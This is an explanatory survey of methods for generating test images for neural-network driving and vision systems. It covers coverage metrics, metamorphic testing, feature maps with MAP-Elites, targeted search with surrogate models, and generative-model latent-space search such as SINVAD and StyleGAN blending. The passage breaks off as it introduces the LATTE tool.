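# Generating test images for vision-based driving systems with learned features

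## What is being tested, and what counts as a test input?

A vision-based driving system is software that uses camera images to steer a car or identify what surrounds it. It relies mainly on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from example data, so engineers can't find out where it will go wrong by reading the program. They have to run tests instead. Recorded footage alone is a weak test because it shows mostly ordinary road and very little of the rare conditions in which cars have crashed. Since 2017, researchers have built tools that produce artificial test images, at first by altering photographs and later with generative models, which are neural networks that output new images.

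### From camera frame to steering angle

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to build a driving system. A modular system splits the task into sensing, perception, planning and control. Its perception networks mark the cars and pedestrians in a frame (object detection), trace the lane lines and find the traffic lights, and separate software plans a path from the results. An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Much of the testing research uses end-to-end steering networks, partly because several are free to download.

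The usual example is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Its input is a frame from a camera behind the windscreen. Five layers of the network pass small filters across the picture, and three more combine the results into one number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in metres. The number is zero for straight ahead, negative for left and positive for right. Other networks of this kind output an angle. The engineers collected about 72 hours of human driving, recording the driver's steering along with the video. Training then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its command and the driver's. The recorded steering was the only training signal, with no labels for lane markings or road edges.

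Even the training data contained artificial images. A careful driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The engineers shifted and rotated frames to imitate a badly placed car, and gave each one a new steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. Most later test generators similarly change an image and work out the correct output for it.

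### Why code coverage does not help

Programmers commonly judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, because a line that never ran could contain a bug that the tests missed. The measure fails for a neural network because the learned behaviour is stored in the network's weights. The code is more or less a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, which runs in full whatever the image shows.

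In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested three steering networks with ten randomly picked driving images. The images ran 100% of the code but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one image. Pei and colleagues proposed that testers use the percentage of neurons activated, called neuron coverage, as their measure.

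Later research has cast doubt on neuron coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which higher coverage did not reliably go with better networks. In one, from 2020, raising neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and even correlate negatively with fault detection. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the network's internal values, which an outside supplier may refuse. Both problems give testers a reason to look at the variety of the images instead of neuron activations.

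### Misbehaviour and the right answer

The system under test is either the network or the whole driving system around it, and the tester wants to expose its errors. A misbehaviour is a wrong output. This is clear for a classifier, which is wrong if it outputs "green" when the light is red. But a steering network outputs a continuous number that hardly ever matches a human driver's steering exactly, so the tester has to set a threshold for how large a difference counts as a misbehaviour.

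*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) derives its threshold for steering error from geometry. The threshold is the error that would carry a car one metre from the centre of its lane in 2.7 seconds, a figure taken from research on drivers' reaction times. At 30 km/h the car covers about 22 metres in that time, which gives a threshold of about 2.5°. At 60 km/h the threshold would be roughly half that. Any count of steering misbehaviours therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

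To call an output wrong, the tester also needs to know the right one. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. Recorded footage comes with an answer, the angle at which the human driver held the wheel, and a simulator can compute an angle from the shape of its road. Pei and colleagues did without either. They fed the same image to several networks built for the same task and treated a disagreement as a probable error. (A mistake that all the networks share escapes this check.)

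Metamorphic testing gets round the problem by relating two outputs to each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, explain it with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of *x* can still run the program on *x* and on −*x*, and if the two results are not equal and opposite, the program has a bug. For driving, a typical relation is that adding fog should barely change the steering angle. The tester takes a seed image, meaning an existing frame with a known correct answer, adds fog to it, and runs the network on both versions. Write *N*(*i*) for the angle that the network outputs on seed image *i*, and τ for the transformation that adds the fog. The network misbehaves when

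|*N*(τ(*i*)) − *N*(*i*)| > ε,

where ε is the change that the tester will tolerate. Nobody has to label the foggy picture.

Reusing the original steering angle for a foggy version of a road image assumes that the angle is still correct. This assumption fails if the fog is thick enough to hide a bend in the road. Researchers call a generated image valid if it belongs to the kind of scene that the system should handle and the answer assigned to it is still correct. A test input is therefore an image together with a defensible expectation about the output.

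### Single images and whole drives

Model-level testing checks a network's output on one image at a time. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares it to unit testing in ordinary software, which checks one component on its own. System-level testing has the network drive a simulated car and records what happens to the car. Its test input is a whole scenario, which specifies the shape of the road, the weather and the other traffic. The simulator renders frames from the scenario as the car moves, and every steering command changes the next frame.

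Bojarski and colleagues tested DAVE-2 in this way before driving it on the road. Their simulator warped recorded frames to match where the network's commands would have put the car, and it counted a human intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane.

Model-level tests, which use single images, and system-level tests, which use a simulated drive, often disagree. Ul Haq and colleagues ran both on three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, using 90 simulated scenarios for each network. A network failed at model level if its average steering error over the images reached 2.5°, and at system level if the car strayed about a metre from the lane centre. The verdicts differed in 41 scenarios for Autumn, 57 for Chauffeur and 54 for Komanda. In all but two of these cases, the network passed at model level and failed at system level.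 One network stayed within 1° of the correct steering angle on every frame of a scenario, but its small errors accumulated and took the car more than 1.5 metres off centre.

In this study, passing on single images did little to predict a safe drive. Between 75% and 80% of the scenarios that a network passed at model level ended in an unsafe drive, compared with 80% to 84% of all scenarios. Failures were more informative, since 74 of the 76 model-level failures across the three networks went with an unsafe drive. These failure rates don't apply to current cars, because the networks come from a 2016 competition and the scenarios included snow and rain, which the competition's test footage did not. For test generation, the results suggest that large errors on single driving images probably reflect a real problem, but finding no such errors does not show that the car will stay in its lane.

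*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) points out that problems in modular systems can also arise from the way modules work together. Testing one perception network on its own will miss these problems.

### Embeddings, latent spaces and generative models

A small colour frame of 240 by 320 pixels is a list of 230,400 numbers, and comparing two such lists number by number is a poor way to tell whether the scenes are alike. An embedding is a much shorter list that represents the image, ideally so that similar images get similar lists. One simple way to compute an embedding is principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the images vary most. A neural network can also compute one. For example, an autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code.

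A generative model's latent space is the space of internal codes from which the model produces images. Each point corresponds to a possible image, so a tester can search the space for images on which a driving network fails. Song and colleagues describe three families of model that recur in this field.

A variational autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds images, but it represents each image as a probability distribution over a small region of the latent space rather than a single point. Training keeps the space smooth, so a code drawn at random from it should decode into a new image that resembles the training data.

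A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Each improves in response to the other until the generator's images are hard to tell from photographs.

To train a diffusion model, an algorithm adds random noise to real images step by step, and a network learns to undo the steps. The trained network can then generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time.

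### DeepTest and DeepRoad

The first tools for driving images did not generate them with learned features. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used nine transformations chosen by hand. Adding a constant to every pixel brightens a frame, and multiplying every pixel by a constant raises the contrast. Other transformations shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image, or add fog or rain with Adobe Photoshop filters. A search then combined transformations and kept the combinations that activated new neurons.

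Tian and colleagues applied the method to Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three steering networks from Udacity's competition. Their metamorphic relation required that, on an altered image, the squared difference between the network's angle and the human driver's be at most λ times the network's mean squared error on the original images. With λ at 5, they counted 6,339 misbehaviours, including 4,448 under fog and 741 under rain. They inspected the reported misbehaviours themselves and judged 130 to be false alarms. The counts depend heavily on λ, with misbehaviours under rain falling from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10.

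DeepTest's images were also crude. Zhang and colleagues objected that its fog looked like a dimmed photograph with smoke mixed in and its rain like lines drawn over the frame, so an error might come from a flaw in the picture rather than in the network. DeepTest's method could not produce snow, which changes the road and the trees in different ways. For DeepRoad, they used an existing image-translation model, UNIT, which combines adversarial networks with variational autoencoders. It maps sunny and snowy frames into one shared latent space and has a separate generator for each kind of weather. To make a sunny frame snowy, the model encodes it and then decodes the result with the snow generator. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Udacity frames and on 1,000 frames each from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, without needing matched pictures of the same place in different weather.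 They judged by eye how realistic the results looked.

With a tolerance of 10°, the artificial snow produced 11,635 inconsistent steering angles from Autumn, 4,839 from Chauffeur and 334 from a third network, Rwightman. The artificial rain produced 5,279 from Autumn, 710 from Chauffeur and 656 from Rwightman. Autumn's figure for rain stayed at 5,279 when the tolerance rose to 20°, 30° and 40°, so every rain frame that changed its steering angle by more than 10° changed it by more than 40°. That looks more like a single failure than 5,279 separate errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is that Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and a generator that repaints each frame separately could distort the flow for reasons that have little to do with rain.

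### A pile of failing images

The error counts from both tools don't show how many distinct weaknesses a network has. Rambo alone produced 4,112 of DeepTest's 4,448 fog errors, which could come from one weakness or dozens. Pei and colleagues had already warned that the number of failing images is a poor measure of a test, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce any number of others with the same root cause. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) distinguishes a failure, which is a wrong output that somebody observes, from a fault, which is the defect in the network that causes it.

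An engineer who wants to repair Rambo needs to know what the failing frames share. The tester added fog to all of them, but they may also share a sharp bend, a low sun or a faded lane line, and these are not labelled. A feature is a measurable property, such as these, by which test inputs differ. One approach, used in *DeepHyperion* (2021), is to have people define the features and then arrange the inputs on a feature map, a grid with those features as axes. This requires experts who know in advance which properties to measure. De Vita and colleagues write that finding inputs on which a network fails is relatively easy, but that grouping those inputs by the features that cause the failures remains largely unexplored.

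## How do testers define features by hand, and what does it cost?

DeepHyperion defines feature-map axes for two systems, a classifier of handwritten digits and a neural network that steers a simulated car. It then uses a search algorithm called MAP-Elites to fill the maps with inputs that make the systems fail or nearly fail. A second version, DeepHyperion-CS, keeps most of the features and changes how the search picks inputs to alter.

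### From expert labels to measurable features

*DeepHyperion* begins with open coding, in which people label examples without a fixed list of categories. Each assessor looks at sample inputs in a web application, names a feature for each input and scores the input on it, usually on a five-point scale. Assessors can reuse a colleague's label or invent one. In a pilot study, two people label every input, and then all the assessors meet to agree on what each feature means and to discuss scores more than one point apart. After the meeting, one assessor per input is enough.

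Three of the developers labelled 30 images from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and then another 600. They proposed boldness, smoothness and discontinuity (breaks in the stroke), and added rotation at the meeting. For driving, four of the developers labelled 40 randomly generated roads and then another 400. They chose smoothness (how gentle the turns are), complexity (how winding the road is) and orientation (how many compass directions it covers). They judged the roads from overhead drawings, not from the camera frames the steering network receives.

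A search needs numbers, so the developers next devised a metric for each feature. They computed candidate metrics for all the labelled inputs and kept those that correlated significantly with the human scores. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, report these results:

| Input | Feature | Metric | Agreement between assessors | Correlation with human scores |
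|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Boldness | Luminosity: number of pixels with a brightness above 127 (the maximum is 255) | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit | Discontinuity | Moves: total distance between consecutive sections of the stroke | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit | Rotation | Orientation: angle from the vertical, found by fitting a straight line to the non-black pixels | Agreed at the meeting | 0.43 |
| Digit | Smoothness | Average angle of the curves in the outline | 66% | 0.05 |
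| Road | Smoothness | Maximum curvature: 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the tightest turn | 95.8% | −0.60 |
| Road | Complexity | Turn count: number of changes of direction by more than 5° | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Road | Orientation | Direction coverage: number of 10° sectors of the compass that the road points into | 89.5% | 0.66 |

Two scores count as agreeing if they differ by no more than one point, so two people scoring at random on a five-point scale would agree 52% of the time. The 66% agreement for the smoothness of digits is therefore poor, and the developers dropped that feature. The road metrics are usable but rough. Their correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 mean that each metric accounts for only 36% to 44% of the variation in the human scores.

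These features are all structural, meaning that a program can compute them from the input alone. For driving, the developers added two behavioural features from an earlier study of driving quality, which describe what the car does on the road. One is the standard deviation of the steering angle. If the network outputs angles *a*₁ to *a*ₙ during a drive, and their mean is *ā*, it equals

√( (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ₜ − *ā*)² ),

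which is high when the network keeps turning the wheel back and forth. The other is mean lateral position, the car's average distance from the edges of its lane. (*DeepHyperion* defines it as the distance from the lane's centre, but treats low values as driving near the edge, which only fits the definition used in later work.) The assessors did not score either of these, so there is no correlation with human judgement to report.

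### How MAP-Elites fills the map

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduces the MAP-Elites algorithm with the example of designing a robot. MAP-Elites returns the fastest robot it can find for each combination of height and weight, whereas an ordinary optimisation algorithm would return only the fastest overall. The results show the designer how speed depends on height and weight. Mouret and Clune call this illumination. In testing, closeness to failure takes the place of speed, so an illumination search looks for the input that brings the system closest to failure in each cell of the map, meaning each combination of features.

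The algorithm needs a description of the input that it can alter. DeepHyperion describes a road as a list of control points along its centre line and joins them with a smooth curve called a Catmull-Rom spline. The algorithm also needs a fitness function, which measures how close a drive came to failure. DeepHyperion uses

*F* = min(*w*/2 − *d*),

where *w* is the width of the lane, *d* is the car's distance from the lane's centre, and the minimum is over the whole drive. A car that never leaves the centre scores *w*/2. The score turns negative when the car's centre of mass crosses the edge of the lane, which counts as a misbehaviour. Lower scores are therefore better for the tester.

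The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate a pool of random valid roads as seeds, simulate a drive on each, and place a varied selection of them on an empty map.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its road.
3. Mutate the copy by moving its control points slightly. If the new road crosses itself, runs off the simulator's square map or ends where it starts, try again.
4. Simulate a drive on the new road, and compute its features and its fitness.
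5. Find the cell it belongs to. Its position along axis *i* is ⌊*α*ᵢ*v*ᵢ⌋, where *v*ᵢ is the value of the feature, *α*ᵢ is a constant that sets how finely the axis is divided, and the brackets mean rounding down.
6. If the cell is empty, put the road there. If another road occupies it, keep whichever has the lower fitness score and discard the other.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

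An example with invented numbers shows why competition takes place only within a cell. The axes are turn count, with *α* = 1, and maximum curvature in 1/metre, with *α* = 100. The lane is 4 metres wide, so *w*/2 is 2 metres.

| Road | Origin | Turns | Tightest radius | Cell | Greatest distance from lane centre | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seed | 3 | 30 m | (3, 3) | 1.2 m | 0.8 |
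| B | Seed | 5 | 22 m | (5, 4) | 1.5 m | 0.5 |
| C | Mutated from A | 3 | 22 m | (3, 4) | 1.4 m | 0.6 |
| D | Mutated from B | 3 | 21 m | (3, 4) | 2.3 m | −0.3 |

The car comes less close to failure on road C than on road B, but C enters the map because its cell is empty. Road D then falls in the same cell and replaces C because the car leaves its lane on D. D descends from B, which is in a different cell. One reason Mouret and Clune give for searching all the cells at once is that the best route to a good solution in one cell may start from another.

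They also warn that some cells will stay empty, either because no road has that combination of features or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell on a driving map is therefore no evidence that the car is safe there.

DeepHyperion-CS changes step 2. CS stands for contribution score, the number of times a road's mutants have won a place on the map divided by the number of times the search has selected that road. Every road starts with a score of 1. Half the time the search still picks at random, and the other half it favours roads with high scores. DeepHyperion-CS also caps the fitness of every failure at −0.1, so making a known failure worse does not improve its fitness. A road that sent the car even further off course than D would not replace D.

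### The simulator makes the images

In the driving experiments, the search generates only the shape of a road, and a driving simulator called BeamNG renders the camera frames as the car moves. The scene is otherwise fixed, with a two-lane asphalt road running through green grass on a clear day, so the tests can expose trouble with sharp bends but not with fog, a low sun or a faded lane line.

This set-up makes it easy to tell whether a test is fair and whether the car has passed. The geometric checks in step 3 rule out impossible roads. The correct behaviour on any road is to stay in the lane, so testers don't have to work out a correct steering angle for each frame.

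### Results in the BeamNG simulator

*DeepHyperion* tested a steering network with the DAVE-2 design. The developers trained it on camera frames from 30 random roads, using the steering angles of the simulator's autopilot as the correct answers. They ran the search ten times for each of five pairs of features, with ten hours for each run. For comparison, they ran DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar roads where the car handles one but not the other.

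They counted the cells that contained at least one failure, on maps with up to 25 intervals per axis. DeepHyperion averaged at least 10.5 such cells for every pair of features. Its best result was 53.4 cells, with mean lateral position and steering variation as the axes, which was 48.3 more than DeepJanus. DeepHyperion also produced 140 to 213 failures in total per run, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus.

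That lead is largely due to how the developers counted. DeepJanus returns only a selection of the roads it tries, while DeepHyperion's figures include every road it generated. In the later paper, Zohdinasab and colleagues counted all the roads that DeepJanus had tried. DeepHyperion-CS then found failures in significantly more cells than DeepJanus for only one of three pairs of features, mean lateral position and turn count. The difference was not significant for the other two. DeepHyperion-CS still covered more of the map, filling more cells than DeepJanus for all three pairs. Compared with the original DeepHyperion, it found failures in significantly more cells for two of the three pairs.

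Zohdinasab and colleagues also compared the generated roads with the network's training data. With mean lateral position and turn count as axes, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in an average of 11.2 cells that contained no training data, and in 9.5 cells where the network had handled the training data correctly. With steering variation and curvature as axes, it found failures in an average of 12.1 cells without training data and in none where the network had handled the training data correctly, which suggests that the network mainly needed more varied roads.

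To find out which features go with failure, the developers calculated the share of failing roads in each cell across all their runs. They marked a cell as dangerous if the share was above 80% and a statistical check showed that this was unlikely to be chance. In *DeepHyperion*, dangerous regions appeared where the car drove near the edge of its lane and either its steering varied a lot or the road had a very sharp turn. The map of the two structural features, turn count and the radius of the tightest turn, had no dangerous regions. The developers concluded that behavioural features may better describe the conditions for failure.

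The conclusion is weaker than it looks, at least for mean lateral position. A failure here means leaving the lane, and a car that leaves its lane has usually spent some time near the edge first. The feature therefore partly describes the failure itself, and an engineer learns little from it about what kind of road caused the failure. The structural map had no dangerous cells, but a later study with a retrained network found cells on a map of curvature against turn count where more than 80% of the roads failed.

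### Aiming at one chosen cell

That later study uses the map differently, to find many failing tests with one combination of features. Engineers need such tests if cars in service start to meet a combination that was rare in the training data, but an illumination search keeps only one road per cell. *DeepAtash* (2023) describes a search that targets a single cell, first applied to digits and film reviews. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) adapts it for driving as DeepAtash-LR.

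The user specifies a range for each feature, from a lower bound *l* to an upper bound *u*. The search measures how many cells away a road is along each axis and adds up the results. For a road whose feature value *v* is above the range, the distance along that axis is

⌈(*v* − *u*) / (*u* − *l*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. To take an invented case, let the target be a turn count from 4 up to 6 and a curvature from 0.04 up to 0.05. A road with 9 turns and a curvature of 0.043 is ⌈3/2⌉ = 2 cells away on the first axis and 0 on the second, so its distance is 2.

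Besides a short distance, the fuller version of the search favours roads that bring the car close to leaving its lane and roads that differ from those it has already saved. It measures the difference between two roads by the number of edits needed to turn one road's sequence of angles into the other's.

Searching for roads in one target cell is wasteful, because most mutated roads fall in other cells. This hardly matters for digits, since a classifier processes an image in milliseconds. But a simulated drive takes minutes, and the search needs one to measure the behavioural features and check whether the car fails. DeepAtash-LR addresses this with a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the outcome of a drive from the shape of the road.

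The LR stands for linear regression. The search spends the first part of its time on real simulations and uses the results to fit three equations of the form

*ŷ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ,

where the *x* values describe the road and the *β* values are weights. The equations predict the steering variation, the mean lateral position and the closeness to failure. From then on, the search simulates a road only if the prediction places it in the target cell or right next to it. Every road in the final results has been through a real simulation, so an error in the surrogate can waste time but cannot produce a false failure.

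Zohdinasab and colleagues first tried DeepAtash without the surrogate on three target cells. In 60 ten-hour runs, it found no failing roads in or next to the target cells. For the same targets, the fuller version of DeepAtash-LR averaged 1.7 to 6.4 failing roads per run inside the cell. The surrogate let the search complete 1.4 to 2.7 times as many rounds. This increase is modest compared with the large change in results, and the experiment does not separate the effect of extra rounds from the surrogate's other effects.

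They then compared DeepAtash-LR with DeepHyperion-CS on eight targets. DeepAtash-LR averaged about 3.8 failing roads inside the target cell, while DeepHyperion-CS averaged 0.06. The gap is partly due to the choice of targets, since each was a cell that DeepHyperion-CS had covered less than average or missed. Even so, the comparison shows that a general map is a poor source of tests for one particular weakness. For one target, neither tool found a failing road inside the cell, and there may be none.

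The generated roads also helped repair the steering network. Zohdinasab and colleagues continued training it on 80% of the roads that DeepAtash-LR had found, and tested it on the rest. The network had previously failed on all of these test roads, but after the extra training it completed between 57% and 75% of them, depending on the features. Its success rate on ten ordinary roads went from 100% to between 93% and 100%.

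### What hand-made features cost

The labelling itself takes little time. Zohdinasab and colleagues write that it took up to a minute per image, and the driving study needed 480 labels, counting the double labelling in the pilot, so the total was at most eight hours, shared among four people. But the assessors have to know the field, and someone then has to invent a metric for each feature and check it against the labels. The assessors in these studies were researchers who specialise in testing neural networks. Engineers at a car company might choose other features, and Zohdinasab and colleagues call for studies with people from industry.

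A larger obstacle is that people can often see a property that they cannot measure. This happened even with the smoothness of digits, which are tiny greyscale images on a plain background. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella write in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* that people could not define measurable features for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The road metrics in DeepHyperion avoid the problem because the program already has the coordinates of the road. With a photograph from a real car, a tester would have to estimate the radius of a bend from the pixels. Measuring how faded a lane line is would need another program, with its own errors.

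The method also needs a parametric model of the input, which is a short list of numbers that the search can change to produce a new valid test. These numbers describe control points for roads and outline curves for digits. A photograph of a street has no such list, and changing its pixels at random produces noise rather than a different street. Zohdinasab and colleagues say DeepHyperion-CS cannot handle object detection in real-world images for this reason, and suggest using generative models instead.

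Finally, the map can organise failures only by features that someone thought of. If a network fails when a tree's shadow falls across the lane, a map of curvature and turn count will scatter those failures over many cells. Adding axes requires much more testing. With 25 intervals per axis, two features give 625 cells and three give 15,625, while DeepHyperion's best average was about 112 filled cells in a ten-hour driving run. For the same reason, the DeepHyperion-CS experiments covered only three of the ten possible pairs of driving features.

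### Axes that a developer can read

The main argument for defining features by hand is that the results make sense without further interpretation. A developer who reads that the car tends to fail on roads with very sharp turns knows which roads to add to the training data. Similarly, one digit map showed that the classifier was likely to misread thin fives that leaned to the left. Even Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, who propose a tool called DeepTheia that takes its features from a neural network, write that involving experts gives more meaningful and understandable axes.

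Hand-defined features also stay the same from one experiment to the next. Turn count means the same thing whichever network is driving, so researchers have used feature maps to compare test generators in a competition and the same generator on different simulators. Feature maps can also help testers choose tests from an existing collection.

However, readable axes do not guarantee a useful explanation. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) compared feature maps with two techniques that highlight which parts of an input influenced a network's output. The study covered two classification tasks, neither of them driving, and collected 48 questionnaires. In 28% of cases, the experts found none of the explanations useful.

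## How do generative models produce new test images?

A generative model produces an image from a code, and changing that code takes the place of moving control points, which DeepHyperion's roads have but photographs lack. Decoding a slightly changed code gives a new image that should still look like a photograph. The tools that work this way differ mainly in how they choose the change. Most of their experiments use digits, clothing or everyday objects, and only one of those described below, with a tool called HyNeA, uses road scenes.

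### The generate-and-test loop

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe a loop that works with variational autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models alike:

1. Pick a starting code. For an autoencoder, encode an image whose correct class is known. For the other two, draw a code at random and tell the model which class to produce, through a class label or a text prompt.
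2. Decode the code and run the classifier on the image. If the classifier already gets it wrong, discard the code.
3. Make 25 copies of the code and add random noise to each.
4. Decode all 25, run the classifier on the images and score how close each one comes to failure.
5. If an image fails, keep it and stop. Otherwise keep the ten codes that came closest.
6. Refill the group to 25. Each new code joins the first part of one surviving code to the last part of another, with fresh noise on top.
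7. Repeat from step 4, up to 250 times.

The noise in steps 3 and 6 turns a code *z* into

*z*′ = *z* + *δε*,

where *ε* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and *δ* is the step size. If a round brings no progress, the search doubles *δ*, and once the score changes again it returns to the original value. It also clips every number in a new code to the range seen while the generative model was training, because codes outside that range tend to decode to nonsense.

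Step 4 needs a fitness function. A classifier outputs a score for every class, and the scores add up to 1. If *c* is the correct class and *s*ₖ(*x*) is the score that image *x* gets for class *k*, the usual fitness is

*f*(*x*) = *s*_c(*x*) − max *s*ₖ(*x*), with the maximum over all *k* ≠ *c*.

This is the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score. It is near 1 for a confident correct answer and near 0 when two classes are almost tied, and it turns negative once a wrong class wins. An invented example starts from a handwritten 4:

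| Image | Score for 4 | Score for 9 | Score for 7 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| A, mutated from the seed | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B, mutated from the seed | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| C, mutated from B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Image B is closer to failure than A, even though its score for 4 is higher, because one other digit also has a high score in B. Image C counts as a failure if it still shows a 4. The classifier's scores can't be used to check this, because a mutation that actually turned the 4 into a 9 would also make the fitness negative.

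The formula needs only the classifier's outputs, so a tester can use it without access to the network's internals. It doesn't apply to a steering network, which has no classes. For that, a tester could instead subtract the actual change in steering angle from the tolerated change, which also gives a negative value when the network fails.

### Searching an autoencoder's codes

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) developed SINVAD, an early tool of this kind, because changing pixels freely tends to produce static. Very few of the possible 28 by 28 greyscale images look like a digit, so most such changes lead away from realistic images. The classifier may mislabel static, but it will never be given such an image in use.

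One experiment compared two runs of the same search, one on pixels and one on the codes of a variational autoencoder trained on digits. Both runs started at random, changed one number at a time and aimed for the same level of unusual neuron activity in the classifier. They did about equally well, but the pixel search produced static, while the code search produced something with the strokes of a digit.

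Blending two images shows the same difference. Let *E* be the encoder, *D* the decoder, and *i*₀ and *i*₁ two images. Averaging the pixels, ½*i*₀ + ½*i*₁, gives something like a double exposure, while averaging the codes and decoding the result, *D*(½*E*(*i*₀) + ½*E*(*i*₁)), gives a single shape somewhere between the two.

SINVAD uses its own fitness function to find misclassified digits. The fitness is infinite as long as the classifier's prediction stays the same. Once the prediction changes, the fitness is the distance between the new code and the seed's code, so the search looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. One drawback is that all mutants that keep the original prediction have the same fitness, so the search has no guidance until one happens to change the prediction.

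An image changed just enough to flip the classifier's label also tends to lie right on the border between two classes. Kang and colleagues print an example that even a person could read as a 4 or a 9. Such an image is poor evidence of an error because its correct label is unclear, but it does help locate the border. They trained classifiers on data in which they had deliberately mixed up some labels of 0 and 1, then counted how often the search could turn one digit into the other. The search's success rate rose steadily with the share of mixed-up labels, while the error rate on the ordinary test digits barely changed until that share was large.

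### Mixing codes in adversarial networks

In an ordinary adversarial network, one small change to the code can alter an object's shape, its colour and the background at once. StyleGAN, a later design, gives more control. An extra network first converts the random code into an intermediate code *w*, which has separate layers. In the StyleGAN2 version, the first three layers mostly set the overall shape and perspective, the next four set texture and finer structure, and the rest set the colours.

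Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, use these layers in a tool called Mimicry. It generates an image, say of a blue car, and looks up the classifier's second choice, which might be "truck". It then generates a truck and blends the two codes:

*w*′ = *κw*₀ + (1 − *κ*)*w*_g,

where *w*₀ is the car's code, *w*_g is the truck's code, and *κ* is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ from layer to layer. If *κ* is 1 for the shape layers and 0 for the colour layers, the result is a car in the truck's colours. An optimiser adjusts the weights until the classifier hovers between the two classes. Aiming at the second choice saves effort, since a classifier that hesitates between 5 and 6 is probably easier to push towards 6 than towards 1. (Detect, a newer tool, changes individual features of a StyleGAN code instead of whole layers.)

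Whether a changed label reveals a classifier error depends on which layers are blended. A classifier that calls a car a truck because of its paint is wrong. But blending the shape layers can produce a vehicle that really is half truck, so the new label may be reasonable.

StyleGAN also comes with a control that trades variety for realism. Truncation pulls a code towards the average code *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*).

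With *ψ* = 1 nothing changes. With *ψ* = 0.6 the code moves 40% of the way to the average, so the image becomes more typical of its class. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) asked whether truncation makes better tests. They ran a search modelled on Mimicry on MNIST digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For each setting they collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer. Two annotators then judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class.

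| Setting | Digits: valid, of 25 | Digits: diversity | Digits: seeds used | CIFAR-10: valid, of 25 | CIFAR-10: diversity | CIFAR-10: seeds used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 504 | 13 | 0.424 | 275 |
| *ψ* = 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 461 | 16 | 0.400 | 252 |
| *ψ* = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 455 | 17 | 0.383 | 158 |
| *ψ* = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 448 | 16 | 0.338 | 118 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 161 | 13 | 0.421 | 255 |

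Diversity here is the average perceptual difference between pairs of valid images. Moderate truncation raised the share of valid digit images from 44% to 80%, with some loss of diversity. The best value of *ψ* is less certain, because the results for *ψ* = 0.6 and *ψ* = 0.5 differ by only three images of digits and one photograph. The clothing images had little room for improvement, since 23 of 25 were valid before any truncation.

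The adaptive setting lowers *ψ* for each seed until the generated image passes automatic checks, so the search can use seeds it would otherwise discard. On digits, it needed about 11 seeds per valid test, compared with 46 without truncation. On CIFAR-10, it hardly helped.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without blending, lowering *ψ* in steps until the classifier's answer changed. For clothing, 93 seeds were enough to produce 25 valid failures. In one case, the classifier accepted an unrecognisable digit but misclassified it once lowering *ψ* to 0.55 had turned it into a proper digit. Truncation pulls an image towards the typical, which should make it easier to classify, so these errors deserve a tester's attention.

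### One step towards another class

The loop takes time because each round has to wait for the classifier's outputs from the previous round. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that doesn't use this feedback. LATTE uses an autoencoder with discrete codes. During training, the autoencoder learns a codebook, a fixed list of entries, and its decoder works only from those entries.

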